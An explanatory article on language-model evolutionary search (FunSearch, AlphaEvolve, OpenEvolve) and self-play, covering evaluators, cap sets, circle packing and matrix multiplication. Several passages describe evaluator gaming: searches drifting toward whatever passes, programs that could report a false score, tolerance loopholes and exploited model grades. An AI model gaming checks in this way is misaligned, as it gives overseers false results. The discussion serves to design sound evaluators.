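# Evolutionary search with language models and self-generated problems as a route to open-ended discovery

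## What evolutionary search with language models and problem-generating self-play are

Evolutionary search with language models is a way of writing computer programs by repeated revision. A language model rewrites part of a program that already works to some degree. Separate code runs and scores each new version, and the highest-scoring versions go back to the model for more rewriting. The best-known such system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tried it on more than fifty open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

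In problem-generating self-play, a model sets problems for itself or a copy of itself, attempts them, and learns from the attempts. The model therefore produces its own goals, whereas evolutionary search needs a person to state the goal. Because of this difference, researchers interested in open-ended discovery (roughly, a process that keeps producing things that are both new and learnable) consider the two methods together.

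### A search on five points

Consider the problem of joining pairs of five points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a loop of four. Hill-climbing, a very simple search method, starts from a single line, adds or removes one line at random, and keeps the change only if the new drawing is legal and has more lines than before. It has the three ingredients of evolution: variation (the random change), selection (keeping the better drawing) and inheritance (the next change starts from the drawing that was kept, so gains add up).

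It also gets stuck. Suppose the search reaches a star, with one point joined to the other four. Adding a fifth line would close a triangle, and removing a line would lower the count, so the search stops there, although a pentagon has five lines and no triangles. A zigzag path through all five points also has four lines, and joining its two ends completes the pentagon. The star and the path have the same count, so the count can't be used to choose between them, but a search that had kept both would have found the pentagon.

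In the field's vocabulary, each drawing is a *candidate*. The code that checks a drawing and counts its lines is the *evaluator*, and the count is the *score*, called fitness in evolutionary computation. The drawing that a change starts from is the *parent*, and parents come from an *archive* of stored candidates and their scores. The *search strategy*, which some papers call a harness, is the rules for choosing what the model sees and how to spend the budget. A *run* is one independent search from a starting program. Several runs give the search width, and the number of successive proposals within a run is its *depth*. Two common methods keep the path in the search alongside the star. *Islands* are sub-populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates, and *MAP-Elites* is an algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each kind, not just the best overall.

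### Why a language model makes better edits

Programs are hard to vary because a random change to one symbol usually breaks them, whereas a small change to one weight of a neural network usually changes its behaviour only a little. Genetic programming, the older field that evolves code through random edits, never really solved this problem.

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, compared random edits with a language model's edits on a small repair task. They took a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, then planted up to five bugs in it (four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor). Each method had to repair everything in a single edit. The success rate of random edits fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with all five in place, random edits failed in every one of 100,000 trials. This is expected because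 the chances multiply; if each repair had a one in 20 chance, all five together would have a one in 3.2 million chance. A language model with 300 million parameters could fix all five together. It had been trained on changes that programmers recorded on GitHub, which included many edits whose parts belong together.

Repair is easier than invention, so a test on an open problem is stronger evidence. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch, the direct ancestor of AlphaEvolve. They compared its language model with hand-designed random edits on the task of building a particular collection of 3,003 vectors. With the model, two of five runs built the whole collection within about 2.5 million programs. The random edits levelled off at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million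 programs, although the team had tuned them using knowledge of FunSearch's best programs. Evolution also mattered, since no run built the full collection when the team switched it off and repeatedly sampled programs from the starting prompt.

A language model's edits are far more likely to work than random ones, but they are also far more likely to resemble each other. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection and let language models edit small programs 300 times in a row, accepting every valid edit. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the edits led back to a program structure that had already appeared, mostly with small substitutions such as "left" for "right". Random edits did not return to earlier structures to a comparable degree. Repetition also occurs when selection is used. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti,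 Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 full evolutionary runs and found that the most frequent edit was tuning numerical constants, and that about 30% of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

### Searching over programs that build an object

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains AlphaEvolve using a larger version of the five-point puzzle. With fifty points, there are 1,225 possible lines and so $2^{1225}$ drawings, or about $10^{369}$. Hill-climbing one line at a time runs into an enormous number of dead ends like the star.

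A few rules describe all 175 lines of the best drawing, the Hoffman–Singleton graph. It consists of five pentagons and five pentagrams, with lines between them. The shapes of each type, and the corners of each shape, are numbered from 0 to 4. A line joins corner $j$ of each pentagon $h$ to corner $hi+j$ of each pentagram $i$, with multiples of five dropped from $hi+j$. A few lines of code can draw this graph. Most of the $10^{369}$ drawings have no description much shorter than a full list of their lines, because there are far fewer short programs than drawings. A search over short programs therefore skips nearly all the disorderly drawings, including dead ends, and concentrates on the regular ones. It can also succeed in more than one way, since many different programs draw the same graph.

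An object's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Loosely speaking, FunSearch looks for high-scoring objects with low Kolmogorov complexity. This helps when the best object is regular, as many of the objects that interest mathematicians are. If the best object is irregular, there may be no short program that produces it.

Speed is the other difficulty. A call to a language model takes far longer than adding a line to a drawing, and when scoring is fast, a conventional search can examine millions of objects in the meantime. Georgiev and colleagues mostly got round this by evolving programs that search for the object. Each program has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best construction it can, and its score is the score of that construction. One slow model call then starts a large amount of fast computation. The drawback is readability, because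 the evolved search program may give no insight into why its result is good. Novikov and colleagues' hypothesis, which seems sensible, is that programs that build the object directly suit highly symmetric solutions and evolved search programs suit the rest.

### FunSearch

FunSearch's main test was the cap set problem, which concerns lists of $n$ numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, added modulo 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0. A *cap set* is a collection of these lists in which no three different members add up to zero in every position; geometrically, no three lie on a line. The problem is to find the largest possible cap set. The largest has 4 members for $n = 2$, 20 for $n = 4$ (the case behind the card game Set) and 112 for $n = 6$. For $n = 8$ there are 6,561 lists, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496 members, according to *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024).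 According to *X-evolve* (2025), which presents a later system for the same problem, picking 512 of the 6,561 lists directly means choosing among about $10^{779}$ possibilities.

In FunSearch, the researchers wrote a fixed skeleton that gives every list a priority, sorts the lists by it, and goes down the order adding each one that does not break the rule. The model rewrote only the function that assigns the priority. The evaluator returned the size of the finished set, or nothing if the set was invalid. In Romera-Paredes and colleagues' code, the starting function returns 0.0 for everything, so it favors no list over another. Each prompt showed the model two earlier versions in order of score, and the model wrote the next one. The model was Codey, an off-the-shelf Google model for code, and its weights stayed fixed.

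The result was a program that builds a cap set of size 512 in eight dimensions. Only four of 140 runs found it, which Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, count as part of a reproducibility crisis. The complaint is fair about the effort of repeating the search, but less so about whether the result is true, because anyone can check in moments that the 512 lists form a cap set, however many runs failed to find them. At a success rate of four in 140, a team would need about a hundred runs for a 95% chance of seeing the result at least once, and readers of a paper that reported only its best run would not know that.

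On a related question the method was much more reliable. The largest cap set in $n$ dimensions grows roughly like $C^n$ for some constant $C$, and mathematicians find lower bounds on $C$ by constructing *admissible sets*, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. (The collection of 3,003 vectors in the random-edit comparison was one of these.) All 15 runs on admissible sets beat the previous bound of 2.2180. An early run gave 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the winning program and noticed a symmetry: the twelve coordinates fall into four groups of three, and cycling the three coordinates within any one group leaves the set unchanged. They restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry, which raised the bound to 2.2202. Fewer than 1% of the full-size sets in the original search space have the symmetry, yet it appeared in all three of the runs that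 reached full size. This is about the best direct evidence there is for the program-space argument, though part of the effect may come from the model's tendency to write tidy, human-looking code.

*A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) has since raised the lower bound on $C$ to 2.2292. *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, November 2026) still lists FunSearch's 512 points in its table of best known sizes. Holden also constructed a record cap set of 1,104 points in nine dimensions, and two of its three layers are FunSearch's set under a change of coordinates.

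AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. According to its developers' comparison, FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines at most, used millions of model samples, and needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any language, needs only thousands of samples, and can spend hours evaluating each candidate on many machines at once. It also benefits from larger models, which FunSearch did not. The total evaluation time can be similar, since a million evaluations of 20 minutes take about 330,000 hours, and so do a few thousand evaluations of 100 hours, which Novikov and colleagues consider feasible. A stronger model wastes fewer proposals, which frees computing time to test each one more thoroughly.

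### From board games to invented problems

Self-play began with games. A program plays against a copy of itself, and after each game it adjusts so that the winner's choices become more likely. The copy improves along with it, so the opponent is always about as strong as the program. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way in 2017 from the rules alone.

The rules determine which moves are legal, when the game is over and who won. They also limit how far the agents can improve. Lehman and colleagues discuss an experiment in which agents playing hide-and-seek learned to build shelters out of blocks, an impressive strategy that nobody had programmed. They point out that progress in all such demonstrations slows and eventually stops, and they attribute much of this to the fixed environment.

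Letting the model invent the problem removes that limit, but it also removes the guarantees. The *proposer* writes the problem and the *solver*, often the same model in another role, answers it, but nothing ensures that the problem makes sense. For example, "Find a whole number whose square ends in 7" looks like a reasonable problem but has no answer. The *solve rate*, which is the share of the solver's attempts that are judged correct, would be zero for this problem, but it would also be zero for a solvable problem that is very hard, an ambiguity that doesn't arise with a lost game of chess.

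The system also needs a way to get the correct answer to each problem. If the problem is to predict what a piece of code prints, the system can run the code. Where no such procedure exists, some systems use a *pseudo-label*, an answer they treat as correct because the model's own attempts agree on it. This works only if the model is not consistently wrong. To encourage useful problems, systems commonly reward the proposer for those that the solver gets right only some of the time.

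### Learning from answers that a program can check

Most of this work trains models by reinforcement learning from checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program grades each one, for instance by comparing the final number with a known answer or by running tests on code. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more probable. Many versions compare the attempts with each other, so the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves.

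Evolutionary search uses the same kind of check, but FunSearch never changed its language model's weights and kept everything it gained in the archive, as text that a person could read. Reinforcement learning stores its gains in the weights, where they can carry over to other problems but are much harder to inspect. Some recent systems do both, using *test-time training* to update the weights while they work on one particular problem.

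Both methods need automatic checking, because people can't mark two million programs by hand. They therefore suit problems in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Evolutionary search also needs a score that rises gradually as answers improve. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's reach for this reason, since a proof is either valid or not, and it was unclear how to score a near miss. Reinforcement learning can work when answers are marked only right or wrong, provided that some attempts succeed.

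Both methods also reward any wrong answer that the evaluator accepts. Peran and colleagues cite a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 turned planning problems described in words into code for an optimisation solver. The solver found a feasible answer 91.1% of the time, but the code expressed the right problem only 0.5% of the time. An evaluator that checked only whether the solver had found an answer would have passed nearly everything. DeepSeek-V3.2 was only making mistakes, but a search or training run that optimises such a score will drift towards whatever passes. Reaching a high score without doing the intended task is called *evaluator gaming*, or reward hacking.

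## Stating a problem so that programs can be scored

An evolutionary search begins with a person writing the evaluator. In AlphaEvolve, this is a Python function named `evaluate` that returns a dictionary of named numbers, and higher numbers are always better. For mathematical problems the function is usually very simple, but in harder cases it may have to train and test a machine-learning model.

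The person also supplies a starting program and puts the comments `EVOLVE-BLOCK-START` and `EVOLVE-BLOCK-END` around the parts that the model may rewrite. The rest stays fixed. The starting program has to run, but Novikov and colleagues allow it to be as crude as a few one-line functions that return constants.

A stronger starting program does not always help. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on eleven problems in computer systems research. One was to finish a job by a deadline as cheaply as possible, using discounted cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. The search did better when it started from a simple greedy rule than from the best published policy, because it explored less when it started from the published policy.

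Placing the markers well can make some errors impossible. When Novikov and colleagues evolved a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, the rule could only rank machines that the scheduler had already found able to run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine. Google now uses the evolved rule throughout its data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing resources as a result.

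### Twenty-six circles in a square

Many of these systems share one test problem: place 26 circles of any sizes in a square with sides of length 1, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A candidate has to produce a centre $(x_i, y_i)$ and a radius $r_i$ for each circle, 78 numbers in all. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) gives the conditions in full. Every circle must have a positive radius and lie inside the square:

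$$r_i > 0, \qquad r_i \le x_i \le 1 - r_i, \qquad r_i \le y_i \le 1 - r_i.$$

No two circles may overlap, so the distance $d_{ij}$ between the centres of any two circles $i$ and $j$ must be at least the sum of their radii:

$$d_{ij} \ge r_i + r_j.$$

The score is $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{26}$. Besides having positive radii, a valid packing must satisfy 104 conditions for the walls and 325 for the pairs. The record was 2.634 before AlphaEvolve raised it to about 2.6359, and the best known packing now scores 2.635983085. *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) proves that no packing can exceed 2.7169. The true maximum is unknown, and the evaluator can't determine it because it can confirm that a packing is valid but not that no better one exists.

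The evaluator also has to check the form of the answer. For a related problem with 21 circles in a rectangle, *SpecEvo* (2026) specifies that the array must have exactly 21 rows of three values, with no value missing or infinite. Missing values matter because, in standard computer arithmetic, every less-than or greater-than comparison with a missing value ("not a number") is false. Code that rejects a packing when a distance is less than the sum of two radii would therefore accept one full of missing values. The evaluator should also add up the radii itself. The packing program in *Escher-Loop* (2026) returns its own total along with the circles, and if the evaluator used that total, a program could easily get a high score by returning a wrong one.

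Computers store these numbers to about 16 digits, so rounding may make two circles that touch exactly seem to overlap by a tiny amount. Evaluators often allow for this by accepting a violation of up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in each condition. Subtracting $\varepsilon$ from every radius makes any packing within the tolerance fully valid, so the tolerance can raise the best possible sum of radii by at most $26\varepsilon$. The tolerance raises that sum by at least $13\varepsilon$, because adding $\varepsilon/2$ to every radius of a valid packing creates overlaps of at most $\varepsilon$.

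OpenEvolve's evaluator uses a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, which can add between 0.000013 and 0.000026 to the sum of radii. Rival results on this problem differ by less than that. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports a sum of 2.635983099 under this tolerance, which looks like a new record. With exact conditions, the same solution scores 2.635982839, which is $10^{-8}$ lower per circle and just below the best known packing. AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows no overlap, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025).

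A tolerance of $10^{-12}$ would be sensible. It is far larger than the rounding error and can add at most $2.6 \times 10^{-11}$ to the sum. Numerical optimisers often leave larger overlaps, but rejecting their packings outright would waste good candidates. The evaluator can instead find the largest violation, subtract it from every radius, and score the repaired packing if all the radii are still positive. Overlapping then brings no advantage. A record should also be checked without rounding. Agarwal wrote all 78 numbers as 50-digit decimals, treated them as exact fractions, and tested all 429 wall and pair conditions with whole-number arithmetic.

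The last digits mean little. Georgiev and colleagues say that further gains on this problem depend largely on how much computing time one uses.

### Choosing what to evolve

The same evaluator can score different kinds of candidate. The most direct is the raw solution, here a list of 78 numbers. A raw solution needs no extra machinery and can express any packing, but a language model has little basis for choosing the ninth decimal of a coordinate. Raw solutions are better suited to short objects whose parts have some meaning.

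A *constructor* is a program that builds the solution by rule. For example, a few lines of code can place 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and put a small circle, of radius about 0.041, in one of the gaps. This packing scores 2.541, or 96% of the best known sum. Constructors are quick to run and easy to read, but they suit regular packings, and the best known packing of 26 circles is irregular. Agarwal reports that it has 78 points of contact and no symmetry. The contacts give 78 equations for the 78 unknowns, and there is no reason to expect a neat formula for the answer.

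For such problems it is better to evolve a *search heuristic*, a program that searches for a limited time. Georgiev and colleagues call this approach *search mode*. Each new heuristic receives the best object found so far and has to improve it. This favours programs that explore widely early in the search and programs that make fine adjustments later, so several heuristics often contribute to the final object. A heuristic's score therefore depends on the object it starts from as well as on its code. For example, a heuristic that improves a packing from 2.6358 to 2.6359 might do badly if it started from an empty square.

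Luck also affects the score, since most heuristics make random choices. In their work on matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues dealt with this by running each program from several random starting points. They recorded both the best result and the share of runs that reached it.

The two approaches combine well. OpenEvolve first evolves constructors for the circle problem, then switches to search heuristics, which may start from the packings already found. *ThetaEvolve* simplifies this by choosing at random between two prompts. One, used 30% of the time, requires an explicit constructor, and the other, used 70% of the time, stresses optimisation. Both limit each program to 60 seconds. The boundary between the approaches is loose. The program in *Escher-Loop* is labelled a constructor, but it contains a random search that makes smaller and smaller moves.

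The problem statement should also specify what the program may start from. In *EvoDuet* (2026), a system that evolves web searches together with programs, one search was for a complete published set of centres and radii for 26 circles, so that the next program could use it. That is reasonable for someone who just wants a good packing, but it means the problem no longer tests discovery.

The most ambitious option is a program that works for every size of the problem. In what Georgiev and colleagues call *generalizer mode*, the program receives the size $n$ as an input, and the evaluator averages its results over many values of $n$. The results need a common scale before they are averaged. With circles, for instance, the sum of the radii can be as large as roughly $\sqrt{n/\pi}$, so large values of $n$ would dominate a plain average. Dividing each sum by the best known sum for that $n$ would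 prevent this.

Georgiev and colleagues used generalizer mode for Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. The evaluator ran each program on many large primes, which determine the size of the grid, and averaged the scaled sizes of the resulting sets. The researchers found this mode harder than search mode, but it can produce a general rule that a mathematician can try to prove. They also found that the programs generalised better when the model saw earlier solutions only for small $n$. This is plausible because patterns are easier to spot in small cases, which also have less detail to imitate.

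### Cascades, several scores and model grades

Thorough tests are slow, and most candidates aren't good enough to need one. An *evaluation cascade* runs a series of increasingly hard tests and drops a candidate as soon as it does badly. For the circle problem, the first stage might give each program two seconds and check that it returns a valid packing, and the second might give it the full 60 seconds. If the first stage removes 70% of the candidates, the average time per candidate falls from 60 seconds to 20. The early stage may also remove good programs that start slowly, such as a heuristic that explores widely for the first half minute, so the first threshold should be lenient. Cheng and colleagues recommend the same approach for computer systems, starting with a rough cost model, moving on to increasingly detailed simulators, and ending with the real system.

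Because `evaluate` returns a dictionary, a candidate can have several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that using several scores often helps even when only one matters. They suggest that this may be because programs that do well on different scores tend to have different structures, so showing the model a mixture of them leads to more varied proposals.

Some systems need a single number, however, and someone then has to decide how much one quality is worth in terms of another. In one of Cheng and colleagues' cases, a program reorders a database table so that a language model reading it row by row can reuse more of its earlier computation. The score was

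$$0.5 \times \text{hit rate} + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{1 + \text{runtime}},$$

where the hit rate is the share of the text that the model can reuse. The formula looks balanced, but it implies some odd trades. Cutting the runtime from three seconds to one adds 0.125 to the score, enough to make up for a fall of 25 percentage points in the hit rate. Cutting it from 300 seconds to 100 adds less than 0.004. It's a good idea to work out a few such trades by hand before starting the search.

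AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as the simplicity of a program. The system can use the grade as another score or to discard candidates that fall short. Discarding seems safer, because a search for higher grades will also find programs that the model wrongly grades as simple. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap models among the loopholes that their searches exploited. To avoid long, obscure programs, they also simply asked for shorter ones in the prompt or reduced the time limit.

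### Placing experts on processors

The evaluator for circles directly implements a mathematical definition. Engineering problems usually need a simulator, as in one of Cheng and colleagues' main cases, which involves balancing the load on the processors (GPUs) that run a *mixture-of-experts* model. This is a language model with many sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few process each piece of text. Some experts are used more than others, so the GPUs that hold them become overloaded while other GPUs sit idle. A balancing algorithm decides how many copies of each expert to make and which GPU should hold each copy, and it must run again whenever demand changes.

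The evaluator was a 168-line simulator that replayed changes in demand based on two public datasets. It measured the balance, defined as the average load on a GPU divided by the highest load, and the time the algorithm took to rearrange the experts. The score weighted the two equally. This problem also has validity conditions. The failures that *SpecEvo* records on it include numbers of copies that do not add up to the budget and placements that run out of room. Rearranging the experts does not affect the model's output, because every copy of an expert performs the same computation.

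The starting program was an open-source algorithm from DeepSeek. It takes the experts from busiest to least busy and assigns each to the least loaded GPU that still has room. This took 540 milliseconds and reached a balance of 0.66, meaning the busiest GPU had about 1.5 times the average load. An unpublished algorithm from a leading AI laboratory reached the same balance in 19.6 milliseconds.

After 300 iterations, which took about five hours and cost less than $10, OpenEvolve had found an algorithm that balanced the load equally well and ran in 3.7 milliseconds. It assigns experts to GPUs in a zigzag order. With eight experts whose loads are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four GPUs, it gives the first four experts to GPUs 1 to 4 and the next four to GPUs 4 to 1, so every GPU has a load of 9. The laboratory's algorithm used the same idea, which the search found independently.

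All of the improvement was in speed. Whether speed was the right thing to improve depends on whether the weights should have been equal, and Cheng and colleagues say they struggled to decide how to set them.

Their other cases vary in how well they went:

| Task | Result | Time and cost of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Run jobs with deadlines on discounted cloud machines | Savings 7% higher on average than with the best published policy | 5 hours, up to $20 |
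| The same task across several regions | 26% cheaper than an adapted version of that policy | 1 hour, up to $5 |
| Assign models to GPUs | 18.5% cheaper than the published solution | 40 minutes, up to $5 |
| Reorder tables for a language model | Similar hit rate, about three times faster | 1 hour, up to $7 |
| Transfer data between clouds | Same cost as the published solution | 1 hour, up to $5 |
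| Compress a model's weights | Similar size, but the model's predictions were 14.2% worse | 12 hours, up to $20 |

The reported gains are only rough. For the placement of experts, the paper's text gives a fivefold speed-up over the laboratory's algorithm, but its summary table gives a twofold one. The search times also exclude the work of stating the problem, which typically took between a few hours and a few days and included preparing the prompts, the evaluator and the experimental set-up. In many of these cases, stating the problem probably took longer than the search.

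### Which problems suit the method

Cheng and colleagues look for three properties in a problem: the change affects a small, self-contained piece of code, the evaluator reliably identifies the better of two solutions, and each evaluation is quick and cheap. Schedulers and load balancers have all three. Protocols that coordinate many machines lack the first, because the relevant code is spread across the whole system. Arbitrary changes to a database query lack the second, since there is no general procedure for deciding whether two queries always give the same answer. Training runs on thousands of GPUs lack the third, because a search with 1,000 evaluations at $300 each would cost $300,000. Cheng and colleagues advise against using the method where a standard optimisation solver can handle the problem.

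Physical experiments are usually too slow for scoring programs, and many need a person to run them. Novikov and colleagues put tasks that require manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope. A simulator can replace some experiments, but the search then optimises for the simulator's score, even where the simulator is wrong.

The score should also rise gradually, which is possible even for some problems that look all-or-nothing. Georgiev and colleagues tried to arrange cylinders so that every pair touched. They got faster and better results with a score based on the distances between the cylinders than with the more obvious count of touching pairs. The distance-based score also gives credit for near misses.

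They scored a problem about long sequences of +1s and −1s in a similar way. The running total of every term, of every second term, of every third term, and so on must stay between −2 and 2. The score was the length of the sequence before the first violation, plus a fraction that reflected how many of the running totals would break the limit at the next step. This gradual score made progress possible, but the search only reached a length of about 200, or 380 after a hint about the kind of sequence to try. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.

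Matters of taste, such as whether a proof is elegant or a design attractive, have no obvious evaluator. For trade-offs that are hard to quantify, Cheng and colleagues suggest showing a researcher pairs of solutions and working out a score from the choices. The same could be done for taste, but a few dozen choices would have to guide the scoring of thousands of candidates, many of them unlike any the researcher had compared.

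## Running the search loop

Once a person has supplied the evaluator and a starting program, AlphaEvolve repeats six steps until the budget runs out:

```
while budget remains:
    parent, inspirations = sample(archive)
    prompt = build_prompt(parent, inspirations)
    edit = ask_model(prompt)
    child = apply(edit, parent)
    scores = evaluate(child)
    store(archive, child, scores)
```

The *inspirations* are other stored programs that the model is given but does not edit. The sampling rule is based partly on MAP-Elites and island models, so it sometimes picks a lower-scoring program that differs from the top-scoring ones.

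Novikov and colleagues illustrate one turn with a program that trains an image classifier. The parent labels 86.2% of images correctly, and the inspiration, an earlier and simpler network, labels 79.6% correctly. The model replies with a short explanation (the network is too small and may overfit) followed by a series of edits. Each edit consists of code to find and code to put in its place, for example:

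```
find:     optax.adam(learning_rate)
replace:  optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
```

This edit switches to a version of the training algorithm that keeps the network's weights small. Another doubles the network's building blocks from three to six. The text to find must match the parent exactly, so ordinary code can apply the edit. The format also keeps the output short, since changing two lines of a 400-line file takes a few dozen words. For very short programs or complete redesigns, the user can ask the model to write the whole block instead.

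In Novikov and colleagues' pseudocode, every child goes into the archive with its scores. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), written by users of the system, describes a stricter rule under which only the top-ranked correct programs go in.

### What the prompt contains

FunSearch showed its model two earlier programs and little else. An AlphaEvolve prompt contains several earlier programs with their scores and the results of running them, then the parent program, the rules for writing edits, and a request for a new idea. It also includes a reminder to keep edits consistent, for instance by defining any new setting they use. Users can add equations, code, advice or research papers as PDFs.

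The system can also vary the prompt in two ways. A template can have blanks, which the system fills at random from several human-written wordings. Three blanks with four wordings each give 64 different prompts, which should make the replies less repetitive. The model can also write instructions for itself, called *meta prompts*. These evolve in a separate archive alongside the programs, so the search can end up with better instructions than the user wrote.

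### Why many evaluations run at once

Edits that build on each other have to be tested in sequence, so long tests can slow the search. A chain of 15 edits, with 100 hours of testing after each, would take about two months on one machine. If 100 machines split each test evenly, the same chain would take 15 hours. A test is easy to split when it consists of independent parts, such as searches from different random starting points.

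AlphaEvolve also works on many candidates at the same time. Each step waits only for its own inputs, and the designers tried to test as many ideas as possible within the budget, even if individual ideas took longer. But a proposal uses the archive as it was at the moment of sampling, so it can miss an improvement that the evaluator is still testing.

Georgiev and colleagues measured the trade-off between speed and total model calls on a problem about autocorrelation, which is roughly the overlap between a function and a shifted copy of itself. They ran 100 experiments with two parallel threads, 40 with five, 20 with ten and 10 with twenty. The results were noisy, but the searches with twenty threads beat the best published bound much sooner than those with two, while using more model calls in total. Many threads therefore suit a researcher who wants results quickly, and few threads suit one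 with a small budget who can wait.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

The best-known result from this loop is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices. It is easiest to start with 2×2 matrices. The ordinary method computes each of the four entries of the answer from two multiplications, for example $c_{12} = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$, which makes eight in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write the seven products as

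$$
\begin{aligned}
p_1 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}), & p_2 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22},\\
p_3 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11}, & p_4 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22}),\\
p_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}), & p_6 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}),\\
p_7 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12}),
\end{aligned}
$$

and the answer as

$$
\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= p_5+p_4-p_2+p_6, & c_{12} &= p_1+p_2,\\
c_{21} &= p_3+p_6, & c_{22} &= p_5+p_7+p_1-p_3.
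\end{aligned}
$$

In $p_1 + p_2$, for instance, the two $a_{11}b_{22}$ terms cancel and leave exactly $a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$.

Strassen's method needs more additions than the ordinary one, but it saves time when the entries are themselves large matrices, because multiplying large matrices takes far longer than adding them. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's formulas multiply two such arrangements with seven block multiplications, and each of those takes seven multiplications of numbers, so the total is 49 instead of 64. The formulas work on blocks because they always keep the $a$ factor to the left of the $b$ factor, and the order matters when multiplying matrices.

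Every scheme of this kind has the same form, which Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* gives as

$$AB = \sum_{s=1}^{r} L_s(A)\,R_s(B)\,P_s.$$

Here $L_s(A)$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $A$, $R_s(B)$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $B$, and $P_s$ is a fixed matrix that determines how much of their product goes into each entry of the answer. A scheme with $r$ terms uses $r$ multiplications, and the smallest possible $r$ is the *tensor rank*. The tensor is a table of 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 numbers, one for each combination of an entry of $A$, an entry of $B$ and an entry of the answer. The number is 1 if the product of the first two entries is part of the third, and 0 otherwise. Finding a scheme with 48 terms means choosing 48 × 3 × 16 = 2,304 weights that reproduce all 4,096 numbers exactly. The problem is hard enough that nobody knows the rank even for 3×3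 matrices.

Saving one multiplication in 49 compounds when the scheme is applied recursively. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices by splitting them into 4×4 grids of blocks five times takes $49^5$, or about 282 million, multiplications with the older scheme and $48^5$, or about 255 million, with the newer one.

### How the search reached 48

AlphaEvolve produced the 48-term scheme indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such schemes. The starting program was a standard numerical optimiser that filled in the weights at random, measured how far the resulting table was from the correct one, and repeatedly adjusted every weight to reduce the error. The lines that AlphaEvolve deleted from this program show that the weights were already complex numbers, so humans chose to search among complex schemes.

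The evaluator scored each evolved program on several matrix sizes by the lowest rank the program found and the share of its random starts that reached that rank. Rank can only fall in whole steps, so the share gives the search a way to measure improvement while the rank stays the same.

The program that found the 48-term scheme came from 15 successive edits. Many of its additions introduce randomness, such as noise in the weights and the target table, which can help the optimiser escape dead ends. The program also shrinks weights that exceed a limit, and it raises and lowers that limit in cycles of 2,000 steps. It penalises weights that are far from a whole number or a half, starting with no penalty and increasing it during the optimisation.

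This penalty is there because the scheme must be exact. Numerical optimisers produce weights such as 0.4998, and a tiny error doesn't prove that an exact scheme is nearby, because some tensors can be approximated as closely as one likes with fewer terms than an exact scheme requires. Novikov and colleagues' evaluator therefore rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number so that the scheme could be checked exactly. They also asked in the prompt for programs that produce weights close to whole numbers, and the evolved penalty implements that request.

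Some of the evolved code is odd. One step, labelled "hallucination", replaces random weights with noise, supposedly to encourage exploration. But the program has already computed the table from the original weights, so the noise affects only the penalties. The penalty for being far from a half depends only on the better of a weight's real and imaginary parts, so a weight with one good part incurs little penalty. The evaluator scores the program as a whole, so a useless or mistaken line can survive if it does little harm. Novikov and colleagues did not test which changes were necessary.

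The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on 54 matrix sizes. It improved on the best known rank for 14, matched it for 38 and fell short for two. Most of the improvements, including the 4×4 one, came from the simple starting program, but for some sizes the researchers did better by adding their own ideas to it.

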